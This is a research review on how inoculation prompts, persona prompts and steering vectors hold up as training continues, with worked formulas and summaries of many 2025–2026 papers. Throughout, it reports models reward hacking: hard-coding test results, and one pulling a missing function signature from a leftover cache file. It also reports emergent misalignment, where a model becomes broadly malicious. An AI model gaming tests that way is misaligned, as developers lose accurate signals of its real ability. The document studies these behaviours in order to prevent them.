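# Durability of Prompts, Personas and Steering Directions Under Prolonged Training

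## Interventions that depend on what a model already understands

Some ways of shaping a language model work only because the model already understands certain words or concepts. A developer can add an instruction to the training prompts, describe a character for the model to play, or push the model's internal activity in a direction that represents a trait such as malice. Each method depends on a meaning the model learned in earlier training, and further training may change that meaning. Developers who use such a method to keep a model from learning a bad habit therefore need to know whether the method weakens as training continues, and why.

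A model "understands" a phrase here only in the sense that the phrase shifts its output roughly as the ordinary meaning would predict. For example, a request for Spanish makes Spanish likely. *Pretrained semantics* is what words, instructions and concepts already mean to a model before the training run in question. A *meaning-based intervention* is any method whose effect depends on pretrained semantics.

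### How training changes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, it learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, followed by a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Most of a model's understanding of terms such as "malicious" or "test case" comes from these early stages.

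At each optimization step in training, the software runs a batch of text through the model and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the right tokens low probability. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change, scaled by a setting called the learning rate. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, which took about 690,000 steps. The model has no separate store of word definitions that a step could edit. The same weights process the prompt and produce the answer, so a step meant to change the answers can also change how the model interprets the prompt.

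Supervised fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer that the developer chose in advance for the model to imitate. Every training step makes those answers more probable. The model picks up whatever the answers have in common, including traits the developer didn't want. For example, if the answers are programs that all pass their tests by cheating, the model learns to cheat as well as to program.

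Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed answers with a score. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so in the basic version of the method each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Because only the score matters, training can encourage *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In an example from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of how the company trained its coding model, the task was to rebuild a deleted feature, and the model recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file.

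### An instruction, a persona and a direction

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction requesting an unwanted behaviour to training prompts, then removes it at test time, so that the model learns the behaviour less. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2, on Python solutions that hacked the one visible test by hard-coding its result. Each training prompt asked for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. They then tested the model with a *neutral prompt*, which left out this instruction. It hacked less and solved more problems properly than the same model trained without the instruction. With two of the four wordings, it even scored higher than it had before fine-tuning, although every training example was a hack. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, did much worse. The usual explanation is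 that a model that already hacks on request has little left to learn from the hacks, but this model did not hack on request before fine-tuning.

A persona is a description of who the model is supposed to be, normally placed in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Developers often use one simply to get a behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompts that combine "You are" with a character description against other ways of eliciting 50 behaviours. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with another paper, instead used a persona as an inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that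 prompt, the finished model still wrote insecure code but had lost almost all of the broader malice. A meaningless trigger string in the same position did not give this protection, and neither did a placebo that closely copied the wording of an effective prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code.

Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt's meaning can come from earlier finetuning as well as from pretraining. They first taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob." They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Using the Bob prompt in this second round kept Spanish from spreading to neutral prompts about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice.", which they had tied to capital letters in the same way, had a weaker effect.

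The last kind of intervention bypasses words. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A *steering direction* is a vector in those activations that stands for a concept or trait, and that a developer can add or remove to change behaviour. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, built one for "evil" by a standard recipe. They collected evil answers and answers showing the opposite trait, ran the model over both sets, averaged its activations within each set, and subtracted:

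$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

Adding $v$ while the model is answering makes the answers more evil. *Preventative steering* adds it during training and removes it afterwards, so that the weights learn the trait less. At a chosen layer $\ell$, the ordinary activations $h_\ell$ become

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \epsilon v$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. Wichers and colleagues regard this as a variant of inoculation prompting that modifies activations where theirs modifies prompts.

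The content of the vector or prompt matters here too. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned on evil data with a random vector of the same length as $v$, the model ended up with 98% of the evil expression that undefended training produced. With random sentences as inoculation prompts, the figure was 97%. Prompts with a related meaning can apparently give partial protection, since those that asked for sycophancy (flattering agreement) left 66% on average, though results varied widely between wordings.

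Variants of these methods are also used in reinforcement learning. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors to vary the model's behaviour during training and so shape what it learns. Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools exist, at the point where its model went wrong. It then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it gives with the hint. This helps only as long as the model interprets the hint correctly.

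Other training methods don't depend on what the model already understands. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a length penalty, which reduces the reward for correct answers that are much longer than a reference length drawn from the other correct answers to the same prompt. Because the penalty counts tokens, it works the same way throughout training, even if the model's understanding of the word "brief" changes. A control token trained from scratch also needs no prior meaning. The developer attaches an arbitrary marker to every acceptable example, for example, and the model learns during training what the marker signals. More training should strengthen that link as long as the data still includes marked examples. The drawback, as Wichers and colleagues point out, is that such methods need data already labelled as desired or undesired, whereas an inoculation prompt needs only a description.

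*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses invented words that a model learns in midtraining as inoculations later. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one such model gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 on prompts like those in training, compared with 0.49 for a model without the intervention. Inoculating in ordinary language worked better on these prompts and about equally well on unfamiliar ones.

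### What "durable" can mean

Researchers ask three different things when they ask whether an intervention lasts.

- **Within a run.** The instruction or vector is present throughout a long training run, and the developer then takes it away. Does it protect as well after thousands of steps as after a hundred? Grant and colleagues tracked this by testing their models every 50 steps over three passes through the data.
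- **Under later training.** The intervention comes first, and ordinary training follows without it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering edits permanently into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned those models on everyday data.
- **Across model versions.** A developer computes a direction on one version of a model and uses it on another. The same worry applies to a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the activations. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) takes an "unsafe persona" direction from a fine-tuned model and adds it to the original. In practice the more common need runs the other way, from an old model to its successor.

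An intervention can be durable in one sense but not in another. For example, a steering vector might protect a model throughout a training run but be useless on next year's version, because the new model encodes the trait along a different direction.

Glass and colleagues measure survival with a *preservation ratio*, the share of an intervention's original effect that remains after further training. If $B$ is some measure of the behaviour, then

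$$P = \frac{B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{later}}}{B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{start}}}$$

where $B_{\text{base}}$ is its value without the intervention, $B_{\text{start}}$ its value just after the intervention, and $B_{\text{later}}$ its value once further training has ended. Take an invented model whose answers average 200 tokens. A brevity edit cuts them to 100, and after some weeks of fine-tuning they average 130. Then $P = (200-130)/(200-100) = 0.7$, so 70% of the effect is left. A return to 200 tokens would give 0. A further fall to 90 would give 1.1, which means that the later training added to the effect.

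The ratio can mislead if the later training changes the behaviour by itself. For example, reinforcement learning that favoured short answers would make any brevity edit look durable. Glass and colleagues checked for this by putting unedited models through the same reinforcement learning. Those models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so the difference came from the edit.

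To measure how well an inoculation lasts within a training run, researchers need to compare the inoculated model with an unprotected model trained for the same number of steps. Suppose that after 200 steps the unprotected model hacks on 80% of neutral prompts and the inoculated model on 20%, a gap of 60 points. If the rates after 2,000 steps are 90% and 60%, the gap has shrunk to 30 points, and the ratio of the later gap to the earlier one is 0.5. If a study reports only the inoculated model's rate, readers cannot tell whether the inoculation is failing or the trait is increasing in both models.

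### Long runs and short tests

The question has become more pressing because reinforcement learning now takes up more of a model's training. The first reinforcement learning runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about five days. After release, Ettinger and colleagues continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and the model improved. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo model. Some evidence suggests the trend is rational. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. For its smallest model, which has only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement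 learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

The main runs in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) last 10,000 steps. Most tests of meaning-based interventions are much shorter, often a few hundred steps. Glass and colleagues used 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning and about 420 of reinforcement learning.

Step counts are a crude measure of training, however. *MiMo-V2.6* charts a run of 30 steps, but each step uses about 25,000 answers and around 3 billion tokens. Wichers and colleagues trained on 24,000 Reddit replies, once through, in one of their experiments, which is fewer examples than a single MiMo step. Learning rates also differ, by a factor of 30 between the MiMo run and the smaller code-optimization model. Durability depends on how far the weights have moved and in which direction, which neither steps nor tokens measure directly.

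Researchers have proposed three views of what happens to these interventions as training continues. Wichers and colleagues suggested, after early signs that inoculation weakened with more steps, that training overwrites the model's initial understanding of the prompt. A second view is that the meaning persists unless training pushes against it. This fits the finding of Glass and colleagues that steering edits lost more of their effect where the training data or method opposed them more strongly. The third view is that the intervention only ever tied the bad behaviour to the training prompt and never prevented it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) support this view, as both describe how the inoculation prompt, or one resembling it, can bring the behaviour back.

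## The view that continued training overwrites the meaning

The idea that training overwrites the meaning of a prompt comes from a few lines in the limitations section of a paper by Wichers and colleagues, who tested inoculation in four settings. In two, toxic Reddit replies and test-case hacking, preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation may prevent less of the unwanted behaviour when training runs for more steps. They tentatively attribute this to overwriting. At first, the prompt's request for a mean reply explains why the training answers are mean. After enough updates, the request may no longer have that effect, and the model would then learn to be mean in general. They propose mixing in data that improve general instruction-following so that the model keeps following the inoculation prompt, but they did not test this.

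The evidence is very thin. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a number or a learning curve for the longer runs, and the coding runs they do report lasted only about 50 to 200 steps. In a blog summary, Wichers and colleagues describe the effect in terms of epochs, or full passes through the data, and limit it to "some cases". Extra epochs repeat the same answers, so the model may have memorised them. Wichers and colleagues also give no results for an unprotected model after the same extra training.

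Still, the hypothesis rests on two plausible premises. The first is that the protection depends on what the prompt means to the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes a control model that saw the same system prompts in fine-tuning but had never learned what the special token in them meant. That model ended up no less misaligned than one without any intervention. The second premise is that training can change what a prompt means. Tan and colleagues were able to inoculate with "You are Bob." after an ordinary fine-tuning run had made it signal Spanish. More training can presumably remove a meaning that a modest amount of training created.

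However, the token's meaning explains only part of the effect. Some of the models in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* learned to associate the token with a harmless topic, such as baking. Their misalignment still fell by an average of 9 points on prompts like those in training and 13 points on unfamiliar ones. For tokens that signalled unsafe behaviour, the reductions were about 32 and 20 points. Whatever caused the reductions with harmless tokens might persist even if continued training overwrites the token's meaning.

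### How much the prompt leaves to be learned

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues sketch a theory of inoculation that shows why an inoculation instruction would protect a model less if it lost its meaning. In their notation, $T(M, C)$ is the extent to which a model $M$ shows a trait in a context $C$. The neutral context is $C_0$, and $C_s$ is the same task with an inoculation instruction $s$ added. $M_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $M_{C_s,O}$ is the model after fine-tuning on a set of answers $O$ with the instruction present. They assume that training converges, so that the finished model, when given the instruction, shows the trait at exactly the level needed to fit the answers, $T^*(O)$.

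Training therefore has to raise the trait from the level the instruction already elicits, $T(M_0, C_s)$, to the level the answers demand. Some share $k$ of that rise carries over to the neutral prompt:

$$T(M_{C_s,O}, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl(T^*(O) - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr)$$

Suppose 90% of the training answers contain hacks, the instruction produces hacks 80% of the time before training, and $k = 0.7$. Training has to raise the hacking rate under the instruction by 10 percentage points, so the rate under a neutral prompt rises by $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ points. If the instruction produces hacks only 30% of the time, training has to add 60 points, and the neutral rate rises by 42. Without inoculation, the training and test prompts are the same, so $k = 1$, and a model that started at zero ends up hacking 90% of the time.

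Wichers and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-4.1 mini, using answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. When the answers were playful and brief, training with a prompt that asked for brevity kept nearly all the playfulness and removed nearly all the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt that asked for playfulness also blocked the empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Across 32 combinations of data, prompt and trait, $k$ was consistently close to 1 and dropped a little for the largest effects. The setup favors the theory, since GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the training answers and rated the results. But if $k$ is near 1, almost everything the model learns under the instruction carries over to neutral prompts. The protection then depends entirely on how strongly the instruction elicits the trait, so a prompt that lost its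 meaning would no longer protect the model.

The theory also predicts that prompts which elicit more of a trait before training will protect better. Wichers and colleagues tested this by comparing many prompts in each setting, and found correlations between elicitation and protection of 0.57 for test-case hacking with the model Mixtral (one caption gives 0.60), 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.90 for a sentiment task with a misleading cue, and 0.69 for the Reddit replies. The comparisons include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of each correlation may reflect only the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. There were clear exceptions. Three sycophancy prompts elicited plenty of sycophancy but protected poorly, and one prompt that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Elicitation worked better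 for ruling prompts out, since no prompt that failed to raise sycophancy above the baseline gave protection.

The prediction failed altogether on Qwen 2, which inoculation protected even though the model did not hack on request before fine-tuning. Qwen 2 is a base model, so it had no prior training in following instructions. The prompts may have become effective during the run, because Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 in a chat format that taught it to follow instructions as well as to write code. If so, the elicitation rate at each step of training matters rather than the rate at the start, and it could also fall during a run.

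The theory doesn't account for such changes, because it uses only the elicitation rate before training and assumes that the run has finished. But it does suggest another reason inoculation might weaken in longer runs. A run that stops early has closed only part of the gap. In the first example above, the neutral rate might be 0.03 after 100 steps and 0.07 after 1,000, even if the prompt meant the same thing throughout. An unprotected model has more to learn, so it gets larger updates and may be near its limit by step 100. A comparison of the two models would then show the protection shrinking. Overwriting is the better explanation only if the neutral rate climbs well past 0.07. Researchers may not know that limit, because they can calculate $k$ only from a finished run.

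### Explaining away

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result from probability theory, treating inoculation as a case of "explaining away". Wet pavement is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if a street-cleaning truck has just gone past. Similarly, a hack in a training answer is evidence that the model should hack in general, but weaker evidence if the prompt asked for a hack. Tan and colleagues had already applied this idea informally to emergent misalignment, suggesting that a model picks up malign intent from its training answers and that a prompt about malice explains the intent away. In their experiments, such a prompt helped even when the answers only expressed odd tastes in art and music.

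The formal version starts from a common way of training with rewards. The developer maximises a reward $r$ but adds a *KL penalty*, a training cost for producing output probabilities that differ from those of a *reference model*. The reference model is a fixed copy of an earlier model, here the one that training started from. The best possible result multiplies the starting probability $\pi_0$ of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with the reward:

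$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula also works in reverse. If the training data contain an answer far more often than the starting model would produce it, the data imply a high reward for that answer. Adding the inoculation instruction makes the unwanted answers more likely from the start, by

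$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

and the implied reward for them drops accordingly. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt,

$$r_{\text{inoculated}}(x,y) = r_{\text{observed}}(x,y) - \beta A(x,y)$$

For example, suppose a hack makes up 80% of the training answers to a problem. The starting model produces the hack with probability 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.40 under the inoculation prompt. Without inoculation, the pressure to learn the hack is $\log(0.80/0.01) \approx 4.4$, in units of $\beta$. With inoculation, it is $\log(0.80/0.40) \approx 0.7$. The inoculation prompt therefore reduces the pressure by about 84%.

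Bhalla and colleagues admit that their derivation assumes concepts are independent and that this assumption often fails. In their formatting experiments, suppressing one stylistic feature often changed others, much as the playfulness prompt blocked empathy in the GPT-4.1 mini test.

The most important feature of $A$ for durability is that both of its probabilities come from the starting model. In an ordinary inoculation run, the prompt acts on the current weights. At step 1,000 the model may still produce the hack 80% of the time under the training prompt, matching the training data, but it may also have begun to do so under a neutral prompt. If both probabilities are 0.80, $A$ recalculated on the current model is $\log 1 = 0$, and the prompt no longer makes the hack more likely.

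A developer could avoid this problem by calculating $A$ once on the starting model and using it as a fixed correction. Bhalla and colleagues give such a correction for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Later changes in how the trained model processes the prompt could not weaken the correction, but it would miss new ways of showing the trait that the starting model did not connect with the prompt.

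The framework also covers steering. Drawing on earlier work, Bhalla and colleagues describe a prompt as adding evidence for a concept and a steering vector as shifting the model's prior belief in it. If these are separate mechanisms, training could damage one faster than the other.

### Why the data cannot hold the meaning in place

The case for the overwriting view is stronger when every training example carries the inoculation prompt, because the data then has no examples of what the model should do without it.

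1. Every training prompt asks for a hack, and every training answer contains one.
2. A model that hacks only when asked can give these answers the same probability as a model that always hacks, and so have the same loss.
3. The data therefore cannot favour "hack when asked" over "always hack". What favours it is the starting point, since a model that already follows instructions and rarely hacks unprompted has less to change.
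4. Suppose that some updates weaken the prompt's effect. The loss rises, and later updates bring it down again. They can do this by restoring the prompt's effect or by making hacking more likely in general, and both fit the data equally well.
5. No example shows honest code under a neutral prompt, so nothing in the loss specifically reverses an increase in general hacking.

This is reasoning, not a measured result, but a simple calculation illustrates it. The calculation treats the hacking rate under the training prompt as the sum of a general tendency to hack and an extra contribution from the prompt, although probabilities do not add so neatly in a real model. If fitting the training data requires a rate of 0.90, the general tendency and the prompt's contribution could be 0.07 and 0.83, 0.60 and 0.30, or 0.90 and 0. The training loss is identical in all three cases, so a developer watching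 only the loss could not tell them apart, even though the models hack 7%, 60% and 90% of the time on neutral prompts.

To test the overwriting view, researchers need to track the difference between the hacking rates under the inoculation prompt and a neutral prompt, or check whether the model responds sensibly when they reword or reverse the instruction. A high rate under the inoculation prompt alone doesn't show that the model still understands the prompt, because a model that always hacks would also have a high rate.

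The argument shows that the data do not protect the prompt's meaning, but it does not show that the model will lose it. If two rules fit the data equally well, the loss does not push the model towards either one, so something else has to cause a shift to "always hack". As long as the prompt makes the hacks likely, the loss stays low and the updates stay small, so they should do little damage to the model's understanding of the prompt.

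One possible explanation is that models generalise broadly by default, as Tan and colleagues write. They suggest that broad solutions may be more stable, or that the cause may be something like grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data switches to a more general solution after much more training. In this case "always hack" is the broader rule, because it doesn't depend on the instruction. However, Tan and colleagues' learning curves show no late switch, as the inoculated trait levelled off early.

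Training on data that contradict the prompt would change the model more. Suppose the prompt asks for a mean reply but the training answer is polite. The model gave that answer a low probability, so the update is large. It makes the model more polite, but it may also teach the model to ignore requests for meanness, or instructions in general. Wichers and colleagues found a sign of this when they trained a model on harmless Reddit replies with inoculation prompts added. It did worse on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, than a model trained on the same replies without the prompts. They saw no such loss when they did the same with honest code.

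This matters because real training sets usually mix good and bad answers, and a developer who cannot tell them apart will add the prompt to all of them. Each good answer may then make the prompt a little less effective against the next bad one. The conflict between the prompt and the good answers causes this damage, rather than training itself, but a longer run would give the damage more time to build up. In a short run, mixed data doesn't always defeat inoculation. When half the coding answers were correct and half were hacks, every inoculation prompt still left Qwen 2 performing better than before fine-tuning.

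Training can also change how a model responds to a request without making the model ignore it. After training on the toxic replies, the inoculated Reddit model was less harassing than the uninoculated one when asked directly for mean replies. Perhaps "mean" had come to stand for the moderate toxicity of the training replies, which averaged 0.36 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. Wichers and colleagues do not offer this interpretation, and they found no such difference for test-case hacking in Qwen 2 or Mixtral.

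*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports the closest measured case of a condition weakening with more training. Nine models learned about the special token from documents describing AI systems that misbehave in the token's context and behave well elsewhere. The amount of text ranged from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on risky advice, misalignment without the special token was lowest for the model that had learned from 300 million tokens, at 0.26 on prompts like those in training, compared with 0.38 for the model that had learned from 1.8 billion. The paper suggests, but does not test, that with more such text the examples of misbehaviour may affect the models more than the condition that limits them. If so, more training moved the models some way from "misbehave in this context" towards "misbehave". But the models were still learning the condition during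 the extra training, whereas the overwriting view concerns a condition that the model understood before the training began.

### Longer and heavier training

There is some evidence that further training can make models worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added simple requirements, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, to 420 maths problems and tested 23 reasoning models. Even the best, Qwen3-14B, met all of a problem's requirements only 51% of the time. On two general benchmarks, reasoning models also followed instructions worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions and reinforcement learning for reasoning both tended to make models follow instructions less well.

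These models date from early 2025 or before. The decline in compliance may have little to do with meaning. It was worse when the models reasoned for longer, and Fu and colleagues could improve compliance by keeping the reasoning short. They think long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. If training had erased the meaning of the instruction, shorter reasoning would not have improved compliance.

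In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument about drift. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer in pretraining, and that instruction-tuning narrows these down to a single assistant character. Reinforcement learning then uses at least as much compute as pretraining, on very different data, and the character can drift substantially. If so, a persona prompt or instruction that relied on the old character might affect the new one differently.

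The drift is possible because rewards do little to distinguish between what Riché and colleagues call motivations, by which they mean high-level internal features that describe the writer more than the situation. They do not claim that models have feelings. A model that is nice and one that only pretends to be nice earn the same reward if they behave the same way in training. A model might also hack because the prompt permits it, or because it has come to exploit flaws in scoring wherever it finds them. The hack earns the same reward either way, which is the same problem as with "hack when asked" and "always hack".

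Riché and colleagues say that nobody has tested the assumptions behind their framework, and that existing experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of motivations from that of actions. They also take seriously the objection that "motivations" are only a human interpretation of patterns in behaviour. Their premise about compute does not apply to every model, since they note in a footnote that post-training still uses relatively little compute in current models, except frontier reasoning models. They do not know how well prompts and similar interventions would hold up under strong pressure from reinforcement learning. They see one reason for optimism, which is that changing a model's motivations need not stop it from earning high rewards, so there is less reward to gain from undoing the change.

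Riché and colleagues list a KL penalty as one remedy, although it restrains everything the model learns and may therefore reduce its capabilities. Another is to continue instruction-tuning during reasoning training, which is close to what Wichers and colleagues proposed for supervised runs. Riché and colleagues expect this to protect the assistant character only as long as the character does not prevent the model from earning higher rewards. If it does, they warn that training may split the character, so the model behaves like the assistant in some contexts but not in others.

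## The view that pretrained concepts persist through later training

The opposing view is that pretraining builds a model's concepts, and later training mostly selects among them and makes some more prominent. If a model has learned the concept of malice from trillions of tokens, a few thousand steps of training on coding tasks will not erase it. A prompt or steering direction that relies on that concept should therefore keep working, unless the data or the reward favours a model that circumvents the prompt or direction.

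The best argument for this view is that later training can change a model's behavior without changing its concepts. A concept such as politeness helps a model predict novels, letters and online arguments, so many of the model's computations depend on it. If a developer then trains the model to be polite, a small change to the weights can make polite answers more likely. Changing the model's concept of politeness would take a much larger change and would not lower the loss any further. Training starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, so it will usually find the small change first.

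### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. Like Riché and colleagues, they start from the many characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Post-training (all the training after pretraining) refines one of these personas, the Assistant that answers users. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that this refinement does not fundamentally change the Assistant's nature.

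The theory treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it asks what sort of character would write $y$ in reply to $x$, and predicts that training will make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. If $h$ is a hypothesis about who is writing, then

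$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code 50% of the time and an ordinary one 0.5% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises to about 50%. If the prompt asked for insecure code, both characters would write it 50% of the time, and the probability of malice would stay at 1%.

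In this calculation, training changes how likely each character is but not what each character would write, $P(y \mid x, h)$. The overwriting view amounts to claiming that training also changes $P(y \mid x, h)$.

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually also works on the post-trained version. In GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion worked as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones, although alignment training had rearranged the geometry of the representations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing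 Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) stresses fixing a direction before the fine-tuning under study, because a direction found by comparing a misaligned model with its original cannot by itself show that the concept was there beforehand.

Marks and colleagues point out that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. On LessWrong, a commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that the theory would also have seemed to fit if models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, since most people who write such code are careless. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberately harmful, and that emergent misalignment was part of what had persuaded them of the theory. The commenter still wanted predictions made in advance.

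### Trait directions from pretraining to the finished assistant

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trait directions persist after pretraining. It uses 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B to build directions for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the prompts described a character called Alex who either had the trait or had its opposite. The model then continued sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model threw out continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended trait. From the rest, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed the direction $v$ by the usual subtraction. To steer a model, they added a rescaled $v$ at one layer:

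$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations in the model being steered and $c$ is the steering strength. Activations vary greatly in size between checkpoints, so scaling by $\mu$ keeps the added vector the same size relative to them.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions moved most early on and then settled. Their cosine similarity to the final direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose steadily from about 0.3. Their content also changed somewhat. For example, the text behind the evil direction became more sadistic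 early in pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning, though directions from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the response to the impolite direction. DPO suppressed the traits most, weakening the responses to the evil and sycophantic directions, and reinforcement learning made only small further reductions. This fits the claim that training weakens the traits it discourages, since the supervised answers are polite and the preference pairs penalise harmful content.

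The results were mostly similar for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, except for the evil trait. Evil directions taken before the model had been trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, although early directions for most other traits still worked.

Successful steering also cannot show that a model's encoding of a concept has stayed the same. Vectors with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction still worked, although the component perpendicular to that direction was about 95% of their length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built evil directions from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. These had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but each raised the evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100. The concept apparently has many usable directions. This helps durability, because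 a vector can keep working after the model's encoding has shifted.

### What changes inside a model during post-training

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at reinforcement learning step by step. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on activations pooled from all of them. Since each feature meant the same direction at every checkpoint, they could define its drift as the change in its average activation:

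$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

The drift was small and gradual, and about ten features accounted for most of it. It was concentrated near the output, with the largest drift at layer 27 of 28 more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems grew weaker.

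Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model without training it. They say this recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, although in the run they tabulate, the steered model did slightly better than the trained one. Most of the gain was in formatting. The share of answers both correct and inside the required tags rose from 5.0% to 19.2% with steering and to 17.5% with training. When they ignored the tags, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3% with steering and to 30.8% with training.

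Longer training brought some real improvement in mathematics, as accuracy ignoring tags rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. But the model may already have had much of the ability that training drew out. In a separate test, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

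The autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so changes in that half would not show up as drift. The autoencoder also fixes every feature's direction by design, so it cannot detect whether a concept's direction has rotated.

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts its memory. They first computed a direction from cases where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct followed the prompt and cases where it followed its memory. They then trained the model in nine ways, five of which used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

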